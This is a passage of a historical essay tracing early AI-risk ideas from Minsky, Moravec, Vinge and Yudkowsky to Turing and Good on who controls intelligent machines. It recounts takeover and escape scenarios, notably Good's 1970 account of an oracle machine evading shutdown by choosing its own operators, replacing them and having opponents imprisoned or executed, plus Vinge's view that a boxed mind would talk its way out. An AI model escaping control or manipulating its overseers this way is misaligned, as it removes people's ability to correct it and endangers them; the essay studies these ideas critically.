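Minsky's examples from fiction also count against docility as a safeguard. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* protect people from themselves, and the computer in *Colossus* sets out to save humanity from an unsuspected enemy. Minsky called these goals allegedly benevolent. A machine can do harm by carrying out a purpose we gave it, or one we would have approved from a brief description. Among his examples, only the Mailman, the villain of *True Names*, has ambitions of its own.

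Stories can illustrate a danger, but they aren't evidence of how likely it is. When Minsky wrote that the slightest accident would be enough, he was claiming that few designs are safe, and he did not argue for this in the afterword. He apparently had an argument a few years later. According to Muehlhauser, the engineer Eric Drexler recalled in 2015 a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky remarked that learning language is, for an infant, a subgoal of getting a drink of water. Similarly, turning the resources of the universe into computers could be a subgoal of a machine trying to play perfect chess. More computers would help with almost any hard problem, so a machine could have a use for the atoms we are made of without having a sinister goal. Drexler was recalling a conversation from 25 years before, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact wording, but the idea makes conflict with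 people a likely result of many ordinary goals, not just of accidents in careless design.

Despite his warning, Minsky did not advise against the research. The warning takes up a few paragraphs of a long essay that is mostly about how little people know of their own minds. At the end of the web version, he was looking for the knowledge that would make machines intelligent and refusing to say "Never". By 1994 he was calling future robots our "mind children". These views are consistent, because someone who fears a badly designed successor can still welcome a good one. But the phrase "mind children" was Moravec's, and Moravec's use of it changed what would count as a bad design.

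### Moravec: why run towards a threat?

Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, argued that intelligent machines are a danger and that we should hurry to build them anyway. He expected them to match human beings within forty years, not only in reasoning. In another paper, Moravec, in *The Universal Robot*, compared the stages of the journey to animal evolution. Industrial machinery without computers behaved about as flexibly as a single-celled organism, and the best robots resembled the simpler invertebrates. A thousandfold increase in computer power would bring them level with reptiles, and they could then work for us as "literal-minded slaves". (Good's lizard, which could not play draughts, had been the first stage of a similar plan.)

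In *Mind Children*, Moravec did not expect intelligent machines to remain slaves. The book's strongest warning is his statement that they "threaten our existence". He explained that even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in any competition with them. He then asked why we should rush into such an era, and answered that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable".

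His reason was that the universe is dangerous. Sooner or later an unstoppable virus will evolve, a large asteroid will hit the Earth, or the sun will expand. Larger and more capable cultures can cope with larger disasters, and larger disasters are rarer. So a culture that grows fast enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever", meaning a chance greater than zero.

That is mathematically sound if the risk falls quickly enough. As an invented example, suppose a culture faces a 10 per cent risk of destruction every century. It has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and roughly a one in 38,000 chance of lasting ten thousand, and it will almost certainly perish eventually. Now suppose that growth halves the risk each century, to 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. The chance of surviving forever is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × ..., or about 81 per cent. This is possible because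 the risks add up to a finite total, just as the calendar steps do in the simple version of Solomonoff's argument.

The argument supports building the machines eventually much better than it supports building them soon. The sun will not expand for billions of years, and asteroids big enough to threaten everyone are so rare that waiting a century for a better design would add very little risk. A deadly virus and competition, which a cautious society can lose, are more urgent worries. But Moravec put the virus in the same sentence as the black hole, even though the black hole does not justify hurrying.

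His argument also depends on the word "culture". If he had been talking about human survival, he would have had to count the machines among the dangers, since he had just said that they threaten us. They would then have to remove more risk than they add. But in a passage that organism.earth reproduces, he expected our culture to evolve independently of human biology and pass "from generation to generation of ever more capable intelligent machinery". That culture would survive a virus deadly to humans, and even human extinction, provided the machines carried on.

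*History of AI Risk Thought*, a later summary, says that Moravec accepted an existential risk in order to deal with other threats. This is true but slightly misleading, because he also didn't think the worst case for humans had to be the worst case overall. He saw the machines as our children and heirs.

### Is it a loss if the children inherit?

Would the arrival of intelligent machines have gone well if, some centuries from now, they had spread through the solar system and no humans were left? In this scenario, the machines know our mathematics, perform our music and remember where they came from. People had fewer and fewer children over several generations, and the last of them died comfortably of old age.

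Moravec could call this outcome benign. Someone who thinks humanity should continue would have to disagree, though the two might agree about every fact in the story. A careful engineer could aim for this world and achieve it, and many people would still call it a catastrophe. If we ask only whether a writer expected a "benign" outcome, the answer depends on which of these views the writer held.

Some further facts might move them closer together. One is whether the machines feel anything, as Good asked in 1970, since a world of machines that feel nothing would be of no value to anyone in it. Another is whether the last humans chose to have so few children or the machines arranged it. Moravec's comparison with a family helps here, because parents usually hope their children will outlive them but don't expect to be pushed out of the house. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Parents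 accept being outlived partly because they will die anyway, whereas a species has no fixed lifespan. I suspect this is why the asteroid and the virus in *Mind Children* matter to his argument. If humanity is certain to die of something, it is more like an ageing parent, and having heirs seems more like a sensible precaution than giving up.

Moravec did not treat the present arrangement as safe for individuals either. In another passage on organism.earth, he wrote that our genes usually survive us in our relatives, but "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". He also wrote that minds that aspire to immortality, including those that began as mortal human beings, must be prepared to adapt constantly from the inside. On this view, some of us might be among the heirs. A reader who believes that a mind could move into a machine and remain the same person will find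 the book far more hopeful than one who thinks the machine would only hold a good copy.

The book's translators or their publishers also seem to have had trouble with this. Carnegie Mellon's entry for the book lists a German edition whose subtitle describes a race between human and artificial intelligence, and a French edition called *Une vie après la vie* ("a life after life").

### Vinge in 1983: the wall across the future

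Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He remembered first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the key passage of the column, which ran to about 900 words. In it, Vinge wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own. Human history would then reach a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", after which people could no longer make sense of events.

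In this passage, Vinge made a forecast about machines and a claim about the limits of forecasting, but he did not predict that people would suffer or prosper. His comparison to a black hole is ominous, but he used it because black holes are impenetrable, and being unable to see the future is no reason to assume it will be bad. The people he described as haunted by the singularity were science fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate to an interstellar future. He joked that to set a story more than a century ahead, "one needs a nuclear war in between" to keep the world intelligible. In the joke, war saves novelists from the machine, which reverses the hope Good may have had in 1965 that the machine would save us from nuclear war.

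### Vinge in 1993: the end of an era

Ten years later, at a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge was much more specific. The abstract of his paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (also circulated as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*), predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Computers or large networks might wake up, or people might become superhuman through close links with machines or through biology. In each case, he expected the new intelligence to create still greater intelligence on a shorter time scale, in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

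Vinge distinguished the end of the human era from the end of human beings. His paper's subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, implies that at least some people could survive. In a 1995 *Wired* interview with Kelly, quoted by Elon University, he said that the closest analogy is the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom. Reptiles also survived the end of the age of reptiles, though they lost their leading position.

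Vinge treated extinction separately, as something that could happen afterwards. He asked how bad the new era could be and answered "pretty bad", with the physical extinction of the human race as "one possibility", but he gave no odds. He then suggested that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and asked readers to think of the ways people treat animals. A superhuman civilisation would still have uses for minds of about human ability, inside devices or as components of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like us, but so single-mindedly devoted to their work that they would be put in a mental hospital today. These might be the nearest thing left to humans. Unlike Good's zombie world, this future could contain minds capable of misery.

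Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come. Machines might be unable to think, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued, or single neurons might do so much computing that existing hardware was ten orders of magnitude too weak. In that case computers would stop improving in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required. Good's loop would then fail at its second step. Vinge thought people would probably remember the result as a golden age and as the end of progress.

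### Why he doubted the safeguards

Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, competition would make it unavoidable, so he considered how to make it safer. He doubted that people could confine a superhuman mind and use only its answers, because a mind that thought far faster than its keepers would eventually get itself released.

Vinge also doubted built-in rules, such as the laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He thought that rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than one without rules, and that people would then prefer the more dangerous kind. His argument depends on how much ability the rules take away. If good rules reduced a machine's performance by one per cent, many buyers might accept the loss, but few would if the rules halved it. Vinge assumed a large loss without estimating it. He regretted his conclusion, because he found Asimov's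 dream of a willing slave wonderful. Such a slave would have a thousand times its master's abilities and could grant every safe wish with 99.9 per cent of its time left over. Vinge added that he might wish to become such a being himself.

That wish led Vinge to the alternative he preferred to explore, intelligence amplification, in which machines make people more intelligent. People were already doing this, often without noticing, every time they improved access to information. It was also probably easier than AI, because engineers could build on the human brain, where evolution had already solved the hardest problems, whereas AI researchers had to work out what a mind is before they could make one. And it would let people take part in the change instead of watching it. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, designing tools for artists and programs to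 use jointly, and running a link of 100 bits a second into the brain, which could help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus.

Vinge had hoped that this route would also prove safer, but he admitted that he could not show it. He was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. Amplified individuals could form what one of his informal reviewers saw as "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also raised a serious objection to his own proposal: humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person. Minsky worried about where an AI would get decent motives. An enhanced human would already have motives, but we know from history that some of them are bad.

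So Vinge saw intelligence amplification as a way to influence how the change began, not as a safeguard, as docility was for Good. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. In his view, people could not stop it but had "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though he conceded that it might not be clear which nudge was right.

### The best he could ask for

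In the most hopeful passage of the paper, Vinge supposed that people could have the singularity they wanted. They would become their own successors. Those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly and might even appear to be masters of godlike slaves, though they would not really be in control. Progress would continue, and people could live for as long as the universe could be made to last. From one angle, he wrote, it would be a time when "we can truly know one another and understand the deepest mysteries".

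Vinge had one small reason to expect kindness from humanity's successors. He recalled that Good had once proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. A powerful machine could have a reason to be gentle with us if it expected to meet a more powerful one that followed the same rule. Vinge loved the idea but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it, that the benefit of following it was hard to spell out, and that he couldn't find where Good had said it.

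Vinge also saw a problem with living forever. He argued that a mind that stays the same size can't do it, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop more than a person. So it has to grow, and he asked what fellow feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, with the person it once was. Moravec had said much the same about minds that aspire to immortality, but he treated it as a practical requirement. The problem Vinge saw arises in the best case as well as the worst, since someone who joins the successors may gradually turn into something that merely remembers her. If such minds can also copy and merge parts of themselves, as Vinge expected, it may not even be clear how many survivors there are.

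This is why he ended by refusing to say whether the new era would be good or bad. He thought our ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly, and he expected few such minds to remain. He wrote that much of what we value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, "need never be lost", but a culture could keep all of these without preserving any particular person.

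## Yudkowsky from 1996 to 2008: from welcoming the explosion to fearing it

Vinge declined to say whether the new era would be good or bad, but one of his young readers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first welcomed it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky, an American born in 1979, recalled borrowing *True Names* from a library and reading that history would reach a place where "extrapolation breaks down". He thought Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading the book, aged 17, he published "Staring into the Singularity", which urged people to reach that point as fast as possible. By 2008 he was arguing that a self-improving machine would probably kill everyone unless its designers first solved a very hard problem.

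Yudkowsky gave reasons for his views at every stage, often in mailing-list posts that still carry their dates. In 2008 he also wrote about his early mistakes. People who change their minds don't always describe their old beliefs accurately, but we can compare his account with what he wrote at the time.

### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky's chain starts with a machine that is less intelligent than people but can redesign itself, which he called a "seed AI", whereas Good's starts with an ultraintelligent machine that already far surpasses any human. The term goes back at least to 7 September 1998, when Yudkowsky, in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, announced a half-finished essay whose joking subtitles included "The Art of Seed AIs". The following year, in *Re: seed AI*, he defined it as an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code. *Re: Human AI to superhuman*,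 a post from September 1998, explains that a seed AI optimises itself, unlike ordinary progress, in which one thing optimises another, as evolution optimises humans. Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus*, which readers have mentioned as a possible earlier source, came out later, in 2000.

The idea of recursive self-improvement is Good's, but the name seems to date from about 2001, and the wording took some time to settle. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote of "self-enhancement". In May 2000, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, he promised to explain how to build "a self-improving or 'seed' AI", and in February 2002, in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, he used the phrase "recursively self-enhancing intelligence". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits his writings of 2001 and 2007 with defining the concept as self-improvement that increases the capacity to improve, not just performance at a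 task. A chess program that learns to play better improves itself, but it improves recursively only if it also gets better at learning.

*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) gives the most detailed early account of how a seed AI would take off. It relates three quantities: the AI's computing power, its intelligence, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power. A more intelligent AI can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence again, even if its computing power stays the same. The AI gets stuck if these gains shrink quickly, but the process sustains itself if each gain leads to another at least as large. Yudkowsky called the point at which this begins the Transcend Point.

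The philosopher Max More was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would leap from there to superintelligence. Yudkowsky found a better argument for this doubt than More had given. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so that level might be a bottleneck for any mind. Yudkowsky replied that people don't wire their own brains, so we can infer little from the human level about a mind that can redesign itself. He expected a seed AI to get stuck before reaching the human level, when it could optimise its code but couldn't invent a new architecture, and then to quickly surpass human intelligence. If it did stop at the human level, he thought it would get past it within ten years. He also conceded, more than once, that More could be right.

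### The argument of 1996

On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced the essay and its "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Two weeks later a critic on the extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed future technology, accused him of something close to worship. Yudkowsky, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replied with an argument about what "Powers", minds far beyond our own, would do. In outline, it runs like this:

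1. Minds act on goals, and most goals serve other goals. We cross a room to get a tissue, and we want the tissue to stop an itch.
2. A mind that questions all its goals will look for one that justifies itself and depends on no other. Yudkowsky called this the Meaning of Life.
3. If there is such a goal, it is the same for everyone, just as a correct explanation of consciousness would apply to all minds.
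4. A Power would question its goals automatically. It would find the self-justifying goal and act on it, unless goals that its makers had built in interfered.
5. If human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know this and won't kill us. If they have none, it doesn't matter whether we die.
6. Yudkowsky couldn't discover the Meaning of Life himself, and creating a Power was a way to find it.

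Yudkowsky concluded that people should create a Power quickly and should not give it anything like Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which might backfire "in a major, major way".

He did forecast safety in this post. He wrote that the Powers would be ethical and wouldn't "knock us off", because he believed our lives have meaning, though he admitted this belief was partly faith. But his recommendation to build them didn't depend on the forecast. Under the fifth premise, human extinction is a loss only if our lives have objective meaning, and in that case he expected the Powers to spare us. So he could still have recommended building them if he had thought it 70 per cent likely that our lives have no such meaning and that the Powers would therefore use us for spare atoms.

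The fifth premise overlooks that a parent can care about a child without believing that every possible mind would have to care too. If things can matter to us in this way, our deaths would be terrible even if a Power had no reason to spare us. The fourth premise has a different weakness, because a mind could find out what is right without wanting to do it.

### 1998: more doubt, same plan

Less than two years later, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky withdrew the forecast. He wrote that he had called the Powers ethical without having "the faintest idea" what the word meant, and that the ultimate good might involve turning humanity into spare atoms. He thought our fate depended on whether superintelligences would still need atoms, whether they would consider humans valuable, and, if so, whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed atoms and didn't value us, he wrote, "we're dead".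 He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and said his views changed from month to month.

He still believed that superintelligences would agree about morality, because "questions of morality are questions of truth". He argued that an AI that keeps redesigning itself may lose an arbitrary goal at any stage and won't get it back. If a goal has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each redesign (an invented figure), it has only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 300. He expected goals with a logical justification to last, because the AI could always work them out again. He gave an 85 per cent chance that, at least for AIs people could design, the logical goals were certain to win beyond some point.

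This argument assumes that the AI doesn't protect its goals. But it has a good reason to protect them, because losing a goal usually makes it less likely to achieve that goal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. If it judges benefit by its current goal, it would normally reject a rewrite that removed that goal, however arbitrary. Even if arbitrary goals did fade, the argument doesn't show that there are logical ones to replace them.

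The philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned a different step, the claim that superintelligence implies morality, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. A mind might recognise what is good and still not be motivated to do it. He therefore wanted to build strong moral drives and a great concern for human survival into the machines. On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He warned that people might get the values wrong. A machine with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep us alive almost for ever, forbid us to change ourselves and even prevent us from relieving our boredom, while we screamed. He gave built-in values a 1 per cent chance of producing a "paradise" where the alternative was extermination. He thought the scheme would also require imposing similar constraints on people as they became more intelligent, which would be a hundred times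 less likely to work, or one chance in 10,000.

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to have the AI look for correct answers instead. He thought it would be immoral even to make sure that it would be kind to humans. But he also wrote that he hoped and prayed its goals would converge on the right ones, and that if they didn't, he had no idea where they would end up. By 1998 he had a vivid picture of how a badly specified goal could lead to disaster, and he concluded that programmers shouldn't specify goals at all. Ten years later, the same danger led him to argue for specifying them with extreme care.

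### A race against nanotechnology

By then Yudkowsky had another argument for speed, which didn't depend on machines being moral. On 8 September 1998, he wrote in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that some generation would have to choose between the singularity and extinction. He said we couldn't assume a 90 per cent chance of surviving the singularity, but we could behave as if the chance were that high, because otherwise we would die in a nuclear war or a "nanowar". He feared that nanotechnology, the construction of machines on a molecular scale, would produce weapons capable of destroying humanity.

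In March 1999 he put humanity's chance of "making it" at no more than 30 per cent. den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted the dates that went with this estimate:

| | Seed AI takes off | Nanowar |
|---|---|---|
| Most realistic estimate | 2020 | Before 2015 |
| Earliest estimate | 2006 | 2003 |

The war came first in both rows, so *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a plan for speeding up the AI, set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005. Yudkowsky presented these as deadlines for beating nanotechnology, not as the most likely dates.

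The critic who posted as den Otter thought a rational person would delay the singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. Yudkowsky replied the same day in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that if only one human could succeed, everybody would sabotage everybody else, and no one's chance could exceed one in a hundred. He concluded that people should create an AI Power as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

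This resembles Good's 1965 claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In both cases, a person can recommend building the machine while expecting it to kill us, if they think the alternative is worse.

The argument for hurrying also assumes that a few more years of work wouldn't make the machine more likely to be benevolent. Yudkowsky thought such work was hopeless. In August 1999 he insisted in *Re: IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)*, "You *cannot* design a controllable self-modifying system." But in a second post on 25 March, he acknowledged that mature Powers might be sensitive to starting conditions, though he worried more that a newly enhanced human would run amok.

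The *Plan* also defines failure oddly. Yudkowsky counted as failure any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, since that would permanently prevent the singularity. He thought billions of deaths would "probably" count as at least a partial failure. Taken literally, the main definition would not cover an AI that killed everyone and then flourished. He may not have intended this, and he did say that most singularity enthusiasts wanted to share the singularity with as many people as possible. But the literal reading fits his belief in 1996 that an ethical machine mattered more than human survival.

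In July 1999, den Otter called the plan "reckless to the point of being suicidal." Yudkowsky answered that he had used almost exactly those words to describe slowing down.

### Friendly AI

In March 2000, in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky still compared goals to facts. He wrote that if intelligent minds converged on the same goals whatever goals they started with, those goals would be like the other things that minds converge on. He accepted that if he and den Otter were superintelligent and an objective third mind decided that they needed killing, the two of them would agree and commit suicide. Den Otter replied that goals depend on who has them, and that there was no evidence to the contrary.

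In the same thread, den Otter also pointed out an inconsistency. Yudkowsky had suggested a "Sysop", a machine that would stop other superintelligences from harming anyone. Den Otter asked how Yudkowsky could already know that the Sysop should forbid harm if only an unconstrained superintelligence could discover what was right. Yudkowsky was beginning to treat some outcomes as worth preventing before any machine had confirmed that they were wrong.

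Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. In September he took time off from *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write what he expected to be a "small subpaper" on Friendly AI. The first version, which Yudkowsky (2001) announced on 18 April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, was 740 kilobytes long, while the rest of *Coding* was 360. His long work on Friendly AI therefore came after the Institute had opened, although *History of AI Risk Thought* presents the Institute as the natural result of his research into AI risk and opportunity. In the overview of his *Plan*, he had wanted an institute to pay for a prototype, support open-source programmers and fund the final seed AI, but he did not list research into making its goals safe.

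In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated the creation of a greater mind and its benefit to the world as separate questions. He wrote that AI psychology would probably differ from human psychology in ways that were "subject to our design decisions". A Friendly AI is designed so that its goals stay beneficial to humans as it improves itself. In 1998 he had given built-in values almost no chance of working, but by 2001 he was explaining how to design a benevolent goal system. According to *Creating Friendly AI*, the Alignment Forum's summary of the book, he focused on how such a system should work rather than on which goals it should contain.

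Yudkowsky wanted to build a mind that had no wish to do harm. He did not adopt Asimov's Laws, and in *What is Friendly AI?* he rejected endless safeguards that force the machine to do some things and prevent it from doing others. He warned that "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." His approach is closer to Good's 1959 advice to give the machines the aim of serving human beings than to Good's 1965 condition that the machine be docile. By May 2004 Yudkowsky thought it relatively straightforward, at least in theory, to keep a precisely specified goal intact while a machine rewrote itself, though five years earlier he had called a controllable self-modifying system impossible.

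### The argument of 2008

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky had written it two years earlier. As in 1998, he argued that an AI that becomes more intelligent also becomes better at writing AI, so it might improve extremely fast. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and grows if it causes more. The comparison is a clearer version of the Transcend Point. His theory of how machines would improve had not changed, so his fear came from a new view of what goals they would have.

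The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence doesn't come with any particular goal. The range of possible minds is enormous, and most of them would not care about us.
2. A machine can harm us without hating us, because we are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".
3. It is technically difficult to make software do what we mean, even when our intentions are good.
4. If the machine improves quickly, people may have no chance to correct a mistake.

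Yudkowsky thought the result would probably be fatal if nobody succeeded in designing a superintelligence to be benevolent, but he did not claim that disaster was certain. He warned against the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the argument that because a superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, the future will be full of them. This argument gives no reason why the superintelligence would have the goal of building them. Predictions of a technological paradise often lack such a reason too, as do predictions of doom that rely only on how powerful the machine would be.

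The first step is weaker than it looks because engineers don't choose a mind at random, even if most possible minds don't care about people. They try to build one that customers will want, which gives them a reason to make it safe. That makes the third step essential, because the argument works only if most attempts to build a benevolent machine fail. Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect this, but in 2008 nobody had a self-improving AI to test them on.

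### What he gave up

Between 1996 and 2008, Yudkowsky abandoned the premise that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what is right and do it. One objection to this premise, familiar from his later posts, starts with a superintelligence that always discovers the most valuable action and takes it. Adding a component that reverses its final choice would produce a second machine that takes the least valuable action. The second machine has the same knowledge as the first and is just as good at achieving its aims. If both machines are possible, intelligence can't be enough to make a machine good.

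By 2004 Yudkowsky had written that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for the machine than "Artificial Intelligence". On this view, intelligence is the ability to steer events towards a target, and the target has to come from somewhere else. He also gave up his fifth premise. Once he thought that human values were worth protecting even if other minds wouldn't share them, he could no longer dismiss every world without an objective meaning of life.

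In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, one of his September 2008 posts about his mistakes, Yudkowsky described his 2001 self as "fighting a rearguard action against the truth", gradually admitting that he might be wrong but finding new justifications for the same plan and never saying outright that he had been mistaken. This is accurate about the plan, since he still intended to build a seed AI, but a little unfair to the earlier texts. He had admitted in 1998 that he had called the Powers ethical without knowing what he meant. And in *Creating Friendly AI* he reversed his opinion about whether designers could give a machine lasting goals, which was more than a new justification.

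The dates are less certain. "Memory fades," he wrote in the same post, and a reader who had followed his work remembered the change as about a year earlier than he did. The Institute later dated its move to safety research to around 2003. The dated texts support a change in stages. He worked on how to design a benevolent machine from September 2000, and by 2004 he no longer described intelligence as supplying its own morality.

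The Institute has also said that it originally wanted to speed up AI because it assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky did expect safety by default in his post of December 1996, but that is a poor description of his writings from 1998 onwards. By then he thought that even a perfectly moral machine might kill us all.

In 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance, so it would also be misleading to say that he saw the danger all along but underrated it. He expected much of the overall danger to come from nanotechnology, but in 1998 he had also denied that we could assume a 90 per cent chance of surviving the singularity. By his own later standards, his mistake was to think that nothing designers did could make the machine safer, and that trying would probably make things worse. He therefore saw no use for extra time, and recommended speed even though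 he feared the result. I think this describes the early programme better than either reading.

Yudkowsky's view of the race changed accordingly. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he answered people who say that careless projects will overtake you if you delay to work on safety. He suspected that they could imagine a rival's success much more vividly than the "thud of six billion bodies falling" after a mistake of their own. By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they described the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

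That changes the comparison he had made in 1999, though it doesn't refute the argument for racing, because a careless rival might really win. If a machine is almost certain to be fatal unless its designers have solved the problem of its goals, finishing first without a solution would not save anyone.

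## Who would control the machine: one owner, many rivals or the United Nations

If a careful project finished first, with a machine that reliably did what its makers wanted, everybody else would depend on what those makers wanted. The early writers wrote less about this problem than about the machine's intelligence, but several discussed concentration of control, in which one state, firm, small group or machine holds a decisive technology. They disagreed about whether one controller would be safer than many, and about whether to fear the people in charge or the machine itself.

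### Turing's masters and servants

In February 1947 Turing gave his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* to the London Mathematical Society. He was designing the machine at the National Physical Laboratory, a state research institution, and expected it to do the work of about 10,000 human computers, the people who did calculations for a living. He divided those who would work with it into masters, who would write its programs and keep finding new uses for it, and servants, who would feed it cards, repair it and collect the data it needed.

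Turing expected the machine to take over the work of both its masters and its servants. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. For example, a device could read values off a curve, so that "girls" no longer had to read them and punch them on cards. The machine could replace the masters too, because somebody can write a program for any technique that becomes routine. But Turing saw "a very real danger" that the masters would resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever a suggestion threatened their jobs.

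In 1947 Turing worried that the masters would block suggestions that a machine could do their jobs. Such suggestions were dangerous only to the masters. So he was warning about people who hold on to control of a machine, four years before he told BBC listeners that machines might take control themselves.

Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, reads the lecture politically. The computer pioneer Douglas Hartree had tried to reassure the public that computers would automate labour and not thought, and Gonçalves takes Turing's remark about the masters as a reply. In his view, Turing wanted automation to affect everyone equally, instead of displacing the lower class of workers for the benefit of a few owners. He places Turing close to the idea that the public should own the wealth intelligent machines create. He also suggests that suspicion of machines "under the control of a few" may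 have helped motivate the child machines of 1950.

Turing's lecture supports part of Gonçalves's argument. Turing told a room of mathematicians that machines might take their work as well as their assistants', and that the mathematicians might behave badly about it. But the masters he describes are programmers who want to keep the machine out of their own jobs. They are not owners, and they don't use the machine to rule anybody. Turing did not discuss in these passages who should own the machine or share in the wealth, so the link between professional jealousy and the ownership of industry is largely Gonçalves's own.

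Turing came closer to the question of control when he discussed access to computers. He thought people who needed an electronic computer would not all have to own one, because they could operate a distant machine by telephone line, with equipment costing at most a few hundred pounds. Many people could then use a machine that only a few ran, but Turing did not comment on how much power this would give those few.

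He also described how the masters might lose control without anyone taking it from them. He said people intended at first to treat the machines "as slaves" and give them only jobs that the user fully understood, but he asked whether this always had to be so. A machine that could modify its own instructions might change them beyond recognition and still do worthwhile work, like a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more. The master of such a machine could no longer predict what it would do.

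### Good's oracle

In 1962, Good observed that machines would benefit from communicating with one another because they could then act as a single machine, whereas human committees have to rely on speech, which is slow. He thought people wouldn't need to work out how to connect the machines, since the machines would suggest a method themselves. He supposed that they would form a hierarchy, and added that if they communicated closely enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

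Two paragraphs later Good wrote that it was desirable to have, "sooner or later", only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. He did not consider that whoever controlled the only machine might abuse it. Perhaps he trusted the United Nations because no single country ran it, but in 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union could each veto decisions of its Security Council. An oracle under UN control would have needed a rule for cases where those two disagreed, and Good didn't propose one.

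Good next describes a summit conference at which an American and a Russian machine agree to become one. The machines "presumably decide" on the merger themselves, and no government approves it. Within a few sentences, Good has moved from a machine that a human institution controls to machines that settle the Cold War on their own. Both versions end with one machine, but Good says who controls it only in the first.

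I read this as a serious proposal followed by a joke about how it might come true. The sentence about the United Nations gives a sensible reason, without humor. The summit is comic, especially since a real one in Paris had collapsed in 1960. "Oracles of the world unite!" adapts the communist slogan about workers, so the American machine enters world government with the other side's slogan.

The joke rests on the argument that intelligent rivals should see that fighting is wasteful. Suppose two machines are competing for resources worth 100, that a war would destroy 40 of them, and that each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 60. Each can expect 30 from fighting and 50 from an equal split, so both should prefer the split. Human governments can make the same calculation and still arm themselves, partly because neither can be sure that the other will keep its word. Machines might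 do better, since after a merger nobody would be left to break the agreement. But a machine built to make America win would accept a merger only if that served America, and its owners might regard the merger as treason. Good's summit works if both machines care about more than their own side, which depends on the proper "motivation" that he took for granted.

In 1970 Good described how a machine could escape its controllers, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. It is the best objection to Good's own oracle. People had suggested being ready to switch off the machine's power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators and recommend paying them well. It could choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, later have them imprisoned or executed.

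The plan begins with advice, which is all an oracle gives. An official who accepted the first few recommendations might never notice a point at which to refuse. A United Nations committee would be as vulnerable to this as any other operator. It would also have no second machine to check whether the first one's advice was honest, because Good's safeguard against conflict ruled one out.

### Cade and *Colossus*: states that surrender to win

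Good imagined that machines would make peace between rival states. In 1966 Cade argued that the rivalry would put machines in power. Muehlhauser quotes him at length, and his reasoning runs like this:

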